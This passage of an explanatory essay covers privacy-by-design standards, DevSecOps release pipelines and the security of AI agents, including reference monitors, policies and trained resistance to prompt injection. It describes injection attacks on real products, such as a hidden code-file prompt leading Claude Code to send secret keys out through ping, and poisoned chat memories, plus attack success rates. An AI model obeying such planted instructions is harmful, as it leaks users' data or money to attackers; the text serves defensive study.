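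The ISO 31700 standard, published in early 2023, covers privacy by design for consumer goods and services. Its first part sets high-level requirements that apply from a product's design until the customer disposes of it, and its second part gives example use cases. Companies follow it voluntarily. It gives managers a more definite checklist than the seven principles, though engineers still have to choose the techniques.

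### An age check that reveals one fact

Suppose a film site has to keep some of its films from people under 18. It could ask for a photo of an identity card, which would give it the customer's name, date of birth and document number. The site needs only a yes or a no. The Registratiekamer's researchers had already noted that a service can grant rights on the basis of age alone, such as half-price travel for people over 65, and that users can carry the proof themselves. A modern version might work like this:

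1. A bank or passport office that already knows the customer's date of birth signs a short digital statement that the holder is over 18. The customer's phone stores it with a secret key that never leaves the phone.
2. The film site asks the phone for proof of "over 18" and sends a random number with the request.
3. The phone shows the customer who is asking and what for. If the customer agrees, the phone sends the statement and signs the random number with the secret key. Somebody who had copied the statement could not do this.
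4. The site checks the issuer's signature against a key that the issuer has published. It doesn't contact the issuer, so the issuer does not hear about the visit.
5. The site unlocks the film, records that the check succeeded and deletes the statement.

If the phone shows the same statement to every site, two sites that share records can still tell that they have the same customer, and the issuer could give them the name. The phone can instead collect a batch of statements and use each one once, but the issuer could recognise the ones it signed. A blind signature prevents this. The phone disguises the statement before the issuer signs it and removes the disguise afterwards, leaving a valid signature on something the issuer has never seen. The 1995 report compares this to a notary sealing a closed envelope without reading the letter inside. Because the issuer cannot see what it is signing,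 it keeps one key solely for "over 18", much as the bank in the report's digital cash example has a different stamp for each value of banknote.

This design uses most of Hoepman's strategies. The site receives only one fact (minimise), which is less precise than a date of birth (aggregate). The issuer knows the customer's name and the site knows the film, but neither can learn what the other knows (separate). The customer sees the request and can refuse it (inform and control).

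The check has weaknesses that cryptography can't remove. A teenager can borrow an older brother's unlocked phone. Customers without a suitable phone or identity document need another method, which may reveal more about them. The site can also undo much of the benefit by asking for a name and email address on the next page, and it would then have to justify collecting them under Article 25 as well.

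## DevSecOps before AI agents

A code change can undo the careful design that protects a film site's customers, and the owner of a busy website may change the code several times a day. DevSecOps teams therefore check every change from planning through release and for as long as the code runs, automating the checks as much as possible.

### From DevOps to DevSecOps

Companies used to have one team that wrote software and another that ran it. Developers wanted to release new features, while operations staff, who had to repair whatever broke, wanted few changes. DevOps joins the two jobs and automates the steps between them, so a team can release small changes often. Gartner's *DevSecOps vs. DevOps* dates the term to 2009. Patrick Debois coined it by naming a Belgian software conference "devopsdays", according to *Catching up with three IT leaders on the role of security*.

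Some companies began releasing software changes very frequently. Etsy, an online marketplace, was releasing 50 or more a day, and Amazon released 50 million in 2014, more than one a second. Both figures come from *Security and Compliance Challenges and Constraints in DevOps*, a chapter of Jim Bird's 2016 O'Reilly guide.

Microsoft's Final Security Review began months before a product was complete, and nobody can hold a review like that 50 times a day. Penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a system, also take too long to set up and run that often. Reviewers often had no finished design to examine, because teams started with a rough idea and changed it as they went. Auditors wanted proof that no single person could alter a live system unseen, and the usual proof was a meeting that approved a few large changes at a time.

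Releasing software quickly also helps security, because small changes are easier to check and a team that can release a feature in an hour can release a repair just as fast. Security specialists therefore tried to build their checks into the automated process. In 2012 Neil MacDonald, an analyst at Gartner, published the blog post "DevOps Needs to Become DevOpsSec", as Hulme (2018) recalls in *The Five Attributes Needed to Succeed at DevSecOps*. SANS Institute's *What appsec can learn from devops* describes Etsy, an early example, and gauntlt, a tool that runs simulated attacks automatically whenever the code changes. The name took longer to settle, and Tischart (2016) was still comparing three versions of it in *DevOpsSec, SecDevOps, DevSecOps*.

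The US Defense Department's *DoD Enterprise DevSecOps Reference Design* (Lam and Chaillan, 2019) divides the software lifecycle into nine phases (plan, develop, build, test, release, deliver, deploy, operate and monitor) and applies security in each. It is meant for weapons as well as office software, but acknowledges that some of the tests weapons need cannot be fully automated. It also aims to automate as much as possible of the "authority to operate", the formal permission a military system needs before it can run, and to keep assessing the risks after officials grant it.

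### One change on its way to release

Suppose an online bookshop wants to let customers attach photos to their reviews. O'Reilly's *Security as Code*, another chapter of Bird's guide, describes the checks this change would go through.

The team starts with a brief threat model. For a small change, it is enough to ask whether it introduces new technology, opens a new way into the system, affects login or access rules, or involves sensitive data. Photo uploads open a new way in, since strangers can now send files to the shop's server. They also involve sensitive data, because phones often store a photo's location in the file. The team decides to accept only images and to delete the location. Threat modelling catches design mistakes such as publishing the location, which a scanner would probably miss because the code would be working as its author intended.

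After a programmer writes code, a colleague reviews it and may notice a password left in it or a missing check on who can delete a photo. Review also discourages insiders from planting a back door, since at least one other person sees every change. At Etsy, a test alerted the security team whenever somebody altered code the company had marked as high-risk.

When the programmer submits the change, a server automatically builds the program and runs the quick checks, which should take a few minutes at most. One is static analysis, which examines code without running it. In this case it finds that the program puts the name of an uploaded file straight into a system command, so a customer could run their own command by putting it in the file name. Static analysis is good at tracing data through code like this, but even the best tools find only some of the problems. A full scan of a large program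 can take hours or days, so the server scans only the changed code and the full scan runs separately.

The dependency scan runs next. It compares the outside code that the program uses with lists of known vulnerabilities, so it cannot find a flaw that nobody has reported. It finds that the library the team chose for resizing photos is an old version with a published flaw, and it stops the build. In 2014, one in every 16 downloads from the largest repository of open-source components had at least one known vulnerability, according to Sonatype, the company that runs the repository and sells scanning tools.

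The same step can produce a software bill of materials, a list of the program's components and their versions. The list is mainly useful later, when someone discovers a flaw in one of those components. In 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, a company with such lists could look up which of its systems were affected instead of having to search for them.

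The server then packages the finished program and signs it with a secret key. Any machine that receives the package can check the signature and refuse a copy altered since the build, but a valid signature is not evidence that the original code was good.

The package goes to a test environment, a copy of the live system, where tools attack the running program. A dynamic scanner fills in forms with hostile input, and the team's own tests attempt forbidden actions, such as deleting another customer's photo. These tests catch faults that appear only when the parts work together, such as a page that never calls the login check. Spreading tests over many machines can keep thorough testing fast. LMAX, a London currency exchange, ran more than 24 hours' worth of tests in under an hour this way.

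Server settings also need checking. DevOps teams write these settings in files, so they can write security policies as code and test the files against them. For the bookshop, one rule might forbid the server from running any program stored in the photo folder. These checks catch unsafe settings even when the code itself has no faults.

Before a new version goes live, it must pass the release gate, an automatic check of all the results. The bookshop's gate might require a valid signature, no failed tests and no known serious vulnerability. Some companies then release automatically, while others ask a person to approve. Lam and Chaillan advise starting with more human intervention at the gates and reducing it as the team gains confidence in the automation.

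After release, teams monitor live systems for problems that the earlier checks missed. Netflix built a program called Security Monkey that regularly compared live systems with the company's security rules and notified the owner of any system that broke them. At the bookshop, an alarm might go off if the photo server began to contact an unknown address. The team could then roll back to the previous version. Lam and Chaillan prefer to "fail forward" by releasing a quick repair, which works if each change is small. Neither remedy recovers data that an attacker has already copied.

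### Too many alerts, and attacks on the pipeline

Scanners raise many false alarms. Suppose one reports 200 problems and 180 are harmless. If each takes ten minutes to dismiss, developers spend 30 hours on false alarms, and the next report will get less attention. O'Reilly's guide recommends tuning the tools and setting a threshold high enough to avoid wasting developers' time. A higher threshold also lets more real flaws through, and a team under pressure to release has a reason to raise it.

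Some valuable checks don't fit the pipeline's schedule. Fuzzing, which feeds a program random input, can take days and may leave the system in an unknown state. Penetration testers find unfamiliar kinds of mistake, whereas most automated tests look for the same kinds each time. Fuzzing and penetration testing usually happen outside the pipeline, so a version can go live before their results arrive.

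The pipeline is also an attractive target, because whoever controls it can put code into the live system. In 2019 intruders broke into SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, and that autumn they tested their method by adding test code to its builds. In early 2020 their malware swapped in a tampered file during the build, so the source code that programmers could inspect looked clean. SolarWinds then signed the result and distributed it as an ordinary update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. Nobody discovered the attack until that December. In 2016, Bird's guide had recommended a threat model for the pipeline itself, along with strict access controls, protected keys and logs that nobody can erase.

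### NIST's framework

In May 2021, partly in response to the SolarWinds attack, President Biden ordered US agencies to strengthen software security. The order gave new weight to the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, had first published as a draft in 2019. Its practices fall into four groups:

- **Prepare the Organization:** write down the security requirements, train staff and make a senior person responsible.
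- **Protect the Software:** keep outsiders and unauthorised staff from reading or altering the code.
- **Produce Well-Secured Software:** design, review and test so that releases contain few vulnerabilities. Most of the bookshop's checks belong here.
- **Respond to Vulnerabilities:** find the flaws that remain after release, fix them and remove their causes.

The framework describes outcomes and leaves the choice of tools to the producer. A weapons maker and a small app company can therefore both use it, but two companies can also follow it with very different rigour. Private companies can adopt it voluntarily, and buyers can use its terms to tell suppliers what they expect.

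The current final edition is Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, from February 2022. Booth, Ogata and colleagues published a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025, with new practices on continuous improvement and reliable updates. NIST's project web page, *Secure Software Development Framework*, still listed 1.1 as the final version when the agency updated it in April 2026.

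In July 2024 NIST published SP 800-218A, a companion to its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) for generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", which are powerful general models that people could also use to cause serious harm. It adds practices for developing a model, such as checking the training data for tampering before use. How an agent built on that model behaves is a separate problem. The July 2026 guide from CIS and SAFECode, which is based on the SSDF, recommends the same testing and review for code written by AI as for code written by people.

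### Evidence that it works

*Identifying the primary dimensions of DevSecOps* (Zhao, Clear and Lal, 2024) reviews 147 academic and industry sources from 2012 to 2021. It cites a 2022 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, in which 58% of organisations had adopted DevSecOps to some extent. Another 18% called their own adoption "spurious", so adoption is a poor indicator of results.

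Studies of DevOps and DevSecOps results mostly measure speed and reliability. Lam and Chaillan promise "demonstrable quality and security improvements", but their six metrics cover delivery times, failures and recovery, and none counts vulnerabilities. The introduction to Bird's O'Reilly guide, *DevOpsSec*, cites a 2015 report by Puppet Labs, which sells automation software. The report found that the best-performing organisations released changes 30 times as often as others and recovered from failures 168 times as fast. This is weak evidence about security because the comparison concerns DevOps in general, and well-run companies may simply be better at both releasing changes and recovering from failures.

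Vulnerability counts are hard to interpret, because a team that installs its first scanner will find more flaws even if its code is no worse. The case for individual checks is much stronger than the case for DevSecOps as a whole. A dependency scan that stops a release with a known flaw keeps that flaw out of the live system. How much the whole practice reduces break-ins remains unknown, and companies that adopt it in name only would make any average less informative.

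Language models now do some DevSecOps work, including reviewing code and repairing flaws. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (Chitraju and Pritom, 2026) maps 21 recent studies, most of which relied on benchmarks or open-source projects. One exception, a study at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, covered about 1.07 million pipeline runs. More than 98% of the system's diagnoses of failures were correct.

### Three working assumptions

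Most of these checks rely on the same input giving the same result. If the bookshop's server rejects a disguised program in a test, the team expects it to reject the same file from a customer. A programmer can also confirm a repair by running the failed test again. Fuzzing results are already harder to repeat because the inputs are random, so newer tools record the random values to let anyone replay them. Agents' behavior is much harder to repeat, since a model may respond to an identical prompt with a different action.

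Engineers also assume that a defect has a location in the code, although this was never entirely true. A static analysis tool flags a line that passes a file name to a system command, somebody rewrites the line, and a new test checks that the mistake doesn't return. Booth and colleagues also count unsafe settings, wrong assumptions about whom to trust and outdated risk analysis as vulnerabilities. Somebody can usually correct the setting or add the missing check, but there is no faulty line to rewrite when a model follows an instruction hidden in an email.

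Finally, an approved version is supposed to stay unchanged. Signatures serve this purpose, as does the "immutable infrastructure" that Lam and Chaillan recommend, in which a team replaces a running component completely instead of modifying it. The behavior of ordinary software can already change after approval when it depends on outside services that change without warning. An agent's behavior can change even if nothing outside it does, because what it saves to memory during one task can alter how it carries out the next.

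## The view that the old principles carry over

Many security researchers accept that agents break the assumptions behind a release gate, but see no need to replace the principles of 1975. They would apply those principles to the ordinary software around the model and rely little on the model itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and four other organisations, makes the fullest case for this view.

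### The model as an untrusted program

Operating systems routinely run untrusted programs. A running program, or process, must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or contact a website, and the kernel allows or refuses each request. The kernel applies the same check whether the program is sound, faulty or malicious. The position paper treats the model like a process that can request anything, while software outside the model determines what happens.

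The researchers doubt that training alone can do this job. Attackers repeatedly defeated the defences built into image-recognition models, and they are now doing the same to language models without much extra effort. More robust models still help because they leave less for other defences to catch, but security must not depend on them.

In the paper's threat model, the attacker can write or alter the web pages, documents, code and tool results that the agent reads, but has no access to the model's internals and has not already broken into the protective software. The researchers assume nothing about the model, which might be well behaved, mistaken or secretly trained to misbehave. They aim to prevent forbidden actions whatever the cause. An attempt that the software blocks in time does not count as a security violation, so the system would still be secure if the email assistant fell for every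 hidden instruction in the mailbox, as long as the software blocked the forbidden actions that resulted.

The trusted computing base consists of the operating system, the sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks a process can reach), the policy and the reference monitor, which allows or refuses each requested action according to the policy. The model is outside it, as are most tools and everything they return. The monitor can be spread across several places, such as a gateway for tool calls and a proxy for network traffic, as long as together they check every relevant action beforehand and nothing can bypass them. Since the model might attack the monitor too, the researchers want the trusted parts to be small and purpose-built.

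For the email assistant, this could work as follows:

1. Before the run, the user sets a policy. The assistant may pay only accounts on a list of suppliers, up to 2,000 euros at a time, and cannot change the list.
2. The model reads the hidden comment in the delivery notice and outputs a call to pay 900 euros to the attacker's account.
3. The monitor receives the call before the bank does. The account is not on the list, so it refuses.
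4. The harness adds the refusal to the prompt, and the model carries on with the genuine invoices.

The rule works even if nobody recognises the comment as an attack, just as a prepared statement prevents SQL injection without having to detect it. However, the same rule would also refuse the first invoice from a new supplier.

The paper sets out five principles for such a system:

- **Least privilege:** an assistant that only summarises email has no payment tool.
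- **Tamper resistance:** nothing untrusted can change the trusted computing base. Text in an email cannot add an account to the supplier list.
- **Complete mediation:** if the monitor watches only the payment tool, the assistant must not be able to pay through the bank's website instead.
- **Secure information flow:** sensitive information does not reach places that should not have it, even indirectly. The assistant may read a contract and may write to a supplier, but may not paste the contract into the message.
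- **Human weak link:** the design allows for people's mistakes, such as approving a payment without reading the account number or writing too generous a policy.

Least privilege and complete mediation come straight from Saltzer and Schroeder, and the human weak link is close to their psychological acceptability.

### Eleven attacks on real products

The researchers tested this framework on eleven attacks against products including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude Code and the coding agents Devin and Cursor. A summary table and the individual case descriptions both list the principles that each attack violated, but their counts differ slightly.

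| Principle | Attacks violating it, summary table | Attacks violating it, case descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 |
| Human weak link | 2 | 1 |

In the summary table, every attack violates secure information flow and at least one other principle. The differences come from three cases, including the attack on ChatGPT's memory, and show that matching an attack to a principle takes judgement.

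According to the case description, the memory attack violated tamper resistance, because a stranger's planted instruction changed the app's memories, which should be a trusted record of the user's preferences. It violated least privilege, because the app could contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it. It also violated secure information flow, because private information went to an untrusted server.

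In the Claude Code leak, a prompt hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out inside the address lookup that the network command `ping` performs. This violated least privilege, because the agent did not need constant access to every shell command with any arguments, and secure information flow, because the keys reached an unknown server. Claude Code already asked for human approval before many commands that could send data out, but it let `ping` run without asking, so enforcing that rule perfectly would not have prevented the leak.

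The agreement on information flow is not very surprising, because the analysis covers only outside attackers. In all eleven cases hostile text steers the agent, so untrusted information has influenced a sensitive action almost by definition. The sample is also narrow, since ten of the eleven reports come from Embrace the Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, which the paper also lists as an affiliation. The cases are good evidence of what a skilled attacker can do to real products, but they give little indication of how often each kind of failure happens.

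### Rules that people can read and tighten

The paper proposes three mechanisms for meeting the principles: provable separation of instructions and data, least-privilege sandboxing with verifiable policies, and information-flow control. It also argues that explicit policies make security easier to evaluate and improve.

People can interpret such a policy. The monitor refused the 900-euro payment because the account was not on the list, whereas nobody can be sure why a model declined a request. Software can also check a policy against a specification. It could prove that no combination of rules lets the assistant pay an unlisted account, while tests of a model cover only the emails somebody thought to try.

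Finally, people can tighten a policy step by step. If a new policy allows only some of the actions the old one allowed, it still refuses everything the old one refused. Removing `ping` from the list of approved commands, for example, cannot allow another command. Retraining a model offers no such guarantee, because a change that stops one behaviour can alter others. The guarantee holds only while the meaning of the rules and the software that enforces them stay the same. It also does not ensure that the agent remains useful, since the tightest policy refuses every action.

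Models can still interpret the request and make a plan while independent software checks each action. CaMeL, for example, runs the model's plan through an interpreter that enforces a policy. The researchers object to letting a model alone decide which actions are allowed, because plain-language instructions are ambiguous and a model's behaviour can vary. A second model acting as a guard has the same weaknesses, and attackers have beaten such pairs by tailoring one part of the attack to each model.

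### The argument from history

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025), from Purdue University and IBM Research, argues for a similar position from history. Standard computers store programs and data in the same memory, which made the buffer overflow possible, and web applications repeated the mistake, which allowed injection attacks. Language models mix the two even more thoroughly, so the paper treats agents as the latest case of an old problem. The principles of 1975, together with defence in depth, guided the people who secured the internet, the web and mobile apps, and Zhang, Su and colleagues expect these ideas to help again.

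Smith found in 2012 that widely used systems had largely abandoned complete mediation, and SQL injection persists decades after a remedy became known. The principles seem to identify the right problems, but it is less clear that agent makers will follow them, since the makers of simpler software often did not.

Zhang and colleagues apply four established security principles to agents. Defence in depth is necessary because no current safeguard comes with a formal guarantee. Least privilege means creating a new agent for each task, which receives only the data it needs and is deleted afterwards. Complete mediation means checking every message to and from the agent. Psychological acceptability means that security shouldn't burden users, so they propose having software write and refine the policies instead of users.

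The AgentSandbox design relies on learned policies, with a fixed, rule-based firewall as a backstop, and assumes that the user's own agent is benign. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not make that assumption and warns against using language models to predict policies. The two groups of researchers start from the same principles but disagree about whether a model may help to enforce them.

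*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes the strongest claim of continuity, describing its design as "the application of unchanged principles to this changed setting". It extends complete mediation, which requires checking every access to a resource, to every step of the agent's loop. It also revives compromise recording, the idea that a system should keep reliable evidence of break-ins it cannot prevent. Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned compromise recording but thought it suited computers only imperfectly.

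### Official and commercial guidance

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) treats AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and advises organisations to protect them within existing security frameworks, using proven principles such as secure by design and defence in depth.

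The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS Open, is more cautious. It considers the older approaches necessary but no longer sufficient, because of prompt injection and the new openings for attack when agents interact. Its three principles call for agents that are human-governed and accountable, bounded and resilient, and transparent and verifiable.

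Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, holds that existing practice needs extending and not replacing. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises its response to a consultation that NIST opened in January 2026:

1. Secure development practices apply to every component, including the model.
2. Traditional security controls remain fully applicable.
3. Security starts with predictable controls outside the agent.
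4. An agent earns more autonomy through continuing evaluation.

AWS presents the external controls as new, although the reference monitor dates from the early 1970s. AWS also expects that specialised agents may one day replace some of the fixed controls, which would put a model back inside the trusted computing base.

The SANS Institute's guidance states, "The model is never the control." Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* explains that an instruction to show users only what they are cleared to see fails as soon as somebody persuades the agent to ignore it. The guidance puts the access check in the database instead. If a person cannot open a record in the normal application, an agent acting for that person should not receive it either, so the software filters search results before they reach the model.

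These documents apply least privilege to how long an agent has access as well as to what it can access. The agencies want credentials to expire when the job is done, and any extra rights granted for a sub-task to end with that sub-task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for an agent's permissions to follow its current task instead of being granted broadly at deployment. The SANS guidance adds that no single component should combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because together they give an attacker a complete route for stealing data.

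Complete mediation means checking each request while the agent runs. The agencies describe a customer support agent that receives broad access when it starts and keeps relying on stored approvals. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can then reach account functions that should have required a new check each time. AWS calls its version a "security box", and every interaction between the agent and the outside world passes through it.

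For agents, fail-safe defaults mean refusing any tool call that no rule allows, which the SANS guidance considers the most critical design pattern for agents. The agencies also want an agent to stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. For separation of privilege, they suggest requiring approval from several agents when the stakes are moderate, and from a person as well when the stakes are high. Several agents running on the same model provide less separation than two people would, because the same hostile text may fool them all.

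The documents that agree are not all independent of one another. AWS's head of agentic security and three of its specialists wrote the SANS chapter with a SANS fellow, and AWS's *Agentic security* presents the chapter as a collaboration. AWS, Google and Microsoft sponsor sessions at the SANS Institute event that accompanies the chapter. AWS also sells AgentCore, which implements the controls AWS recommends. The government agencies' support counts for more because they have no products to sell.

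The agencies are also the most cautious about what the principles can currently achieve. They recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude an assistant that pays invoices, however carefully its owner applied the principles. They tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and say that flaws in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

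### Could anyone have met the principles?

An agent's maker could have met the principles that an attack violated only if somebody could have written, in advance, a policy that blocks the attack and still lets the agent do its normal work. Listing the violated principles after the attack does not show that such a policy was possible.

The Claude Code leak passes the first two tests easily, since requiring approval for `ping` would have blocked this route with little downside. The third is harder because the product's makers had already thought about commands that send data out and still missed one that does so as a side effect. A rule that no outside text may enter the memories would stop the ChatGPT memory attack, but it would also block reasonable requests, such as asking the app to remember the dates in a hotel confirmation.

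The paper describes the other nine attacks in an appendix, with a reservation about every defence it suggests. Some defences are fairly simple, such as preventing the coding agent Amp from editing its own settings file. For an attack on ChatGPT's browsing agent, Operator, the researchers reject human confirmation of every page visit as too burdensome and call the better alternatives an open problem. They can therefore claim only that the principles could have prevented these attacks if somebody had found a way to implement them.

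Few products had tried to apply the old principles. Kim and colleagues examined the defences of six open-source agents and found that none used information-flow control, formal verification or identity management. Only Codex had its own access control, although the developers of others suggested running the whole agent in an isolated container. The agents have changed since, but the survey supports the view in one respect. Successful attacks on products that lack these defences don't show that the principles fail when applied, though they don't show that the principles would work either.

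The position paper concedes two larger difficulties. The first is that the policy has to change with the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same group, gives the example of a browser agent that has to post a comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write, but it may need to read a second issue that the first depends on. The software could clear the agent's history and work out a new policy from scratch, which is secure but discards useful context. If it keeps the history, text planted by an attacker may influence the new permissions.

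*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents could come closer to least privilege than human staff ever did. Companies gave employees permissions by role because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can calculate the permissions when it assigns the work. But something has to interpret that text, and if a language model does it, the trusted computing base again contains a component that may answer differently each time. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate monitor gets wrong, and they suspect that provable defences built on such a component may be impossible.

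The other difficulty is that the software enforcing a rule may lack the information needed to apply it as people intend. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, because these show what a click will do. This helps with browsers, but agents also use command lines, programming tools and many other interfaces, and each needs a suitable place for the check.

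Checks on single actions also miss some harm. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues that security depends on an agent's behaviour over time and across components. The email assistant might have permission both to read a contract and to write to a supplier, so a check would have to look at the sequence of actions to detect a leak. Secure information flow is meant to catch such sequences, but tracking information through a language model is an unsolved problem.

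Some rules are too vague to enforce. "Do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive, which varies with the situation, and the position paper accepts that formal policy languages cannot express this rule. Software also cannot prove that a formal policy matches a sentence in everyday language, because the sentence is ambiguous. Even perfect enforcement therefore guarantees only the rules that somebody wrote down. The monitor in the invoice example would approve a second payment of the same bill, because the account is on the list, the amount is under 2,000 euros and the user wrote no rule against duplicates.

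## Three views that the old principles are not enough

A user who loses money to a duplicate invoice can add a rule against duplicates, but the next mistake will be different. In response to gaps like this, some critics of the 1975 principles want models that can recognise a bad action, others want new concepts of security and privacy, and others want people to give agents less control.

### The model must be able to judge

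On this view, no fixed rule about accounts or web addresses can distinguish a legitimate order to pay in a genuine invoice from a hostile one in the hidden comment. Because the distinction depends on meaning, developers should leave the decision to a component that can process meaning, and train that component to decide well. AgentDyn, a benchmark whose legitimate tasks include helpful instructions from third parties, tests agents on this distinction.

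Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology have tried to train this judgement directly. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes their system, PIPETTE, which retrains an agent to check before each action whether the action serves what the user asked for. After this training, standard injection attacks succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on average on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. The training did not make the agents overcautious either. When nobody attacked it, the small model Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its tasks, up from 61.86% before. PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags, blocked slightly more attacks in one test, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks because it also lost the data in those documents.

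Training on more attacks does not reliably produce better judgement. The researchers ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, and one found 7,132 working attacks while the other found 4,282. They trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three new attacks on 40 tasks where simple attacks had already worked. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy with more training examples on 19 tasks and the other copy on 11. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the team's four set-ups. The researchers suspect that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it keeps rewording that trick.

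The large developers' models have quickly become better at resisting attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gives success rates on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark of about 0.1% for single attempts and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts the attack to the defence.

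Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's July comparison of its own models with other companies' models. Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, and Opus 5 did better in the July comparison.

Most such figures come from developers, but Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now publishes its own, using private test items to keep them out of training data. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted injection best, with Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's 17 tests but still came last on injection, which is mild evidence of the tracker's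 independence.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success on repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% within 100 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% within 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier |
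| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 2.3% within 15 | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 64.7% within 15 | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | 94.3% within 15 | iAfrica |

Rows from different sources are hard to compare. Opus 4.8 looks weaker than Opus 4.7 on single attempts, probably because the two faced different tests. A model's score also depends on what it is doing. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

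The attacker's route also matters. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for that model, which withstood 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect injections arrive in outside content, and they are the kind the email assistant faces. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in the previous generation.

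If attacks succeed 0.1% of the time, a million attempts produce about 1,000 successes. An attacker who sent the delivery notice to a million email assistants, and got 900 euros from each one that obeyed, would collect about 900,000 euros for the price of a million emails. At GPT-6 Sol's 2.87%, the same mailing would succeed about 28,700 times. These estimates are for skilled attacks, and real attacks are often cruder than those in a benchmark. But attempts on this scale do happen. In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times. Even the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed on 0.3% of attempts.

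The average also hides weak spots. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time instead of 63%. Most likely, almost all attempts failed in some scenarios but attacks succeeded quickly in others, which an attacker can look for.

The best reply to this view is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's rules). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had generally tested them with a fixed list of attacks or with weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and attacks devised by people, and succeeded more than 90% of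 the time against most of the twelve. A defender has to publish or deploy something first, and the attacker can then study it for as long as necessary.

The study does not settle how today's strongest models would fare, since they resist attacks much better than earlier ones, even when attackers get many tries. But adaptive attacks still succeed more often than fixed ones. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times hijacked PIPETTE-trained agents on up to 10% of the 40 chosen weak spots. Resistance can also decline. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI saying it changed when the two models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Even so, Gray Swan's tracker shows low break rates for GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts, 1.4% for requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons.

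Better judgement therefore reduces the number of successful attacks but does not limit the damage from each. Anthropic's engineers say that defences in the model "can't stand alone" because a model's behaviour is probabilistic. They also point out that their models judge what is normal by the user's intentions. In the phishing exercise, the order came from the user, so the classifiers had nothing unusual to detect. But fixed rules still fail on the duplicate invoice, because somebody or something has to notice that the bill is a repeat. A model that does so 99% of the time is useful as long as software limits what happens in the other 1%.

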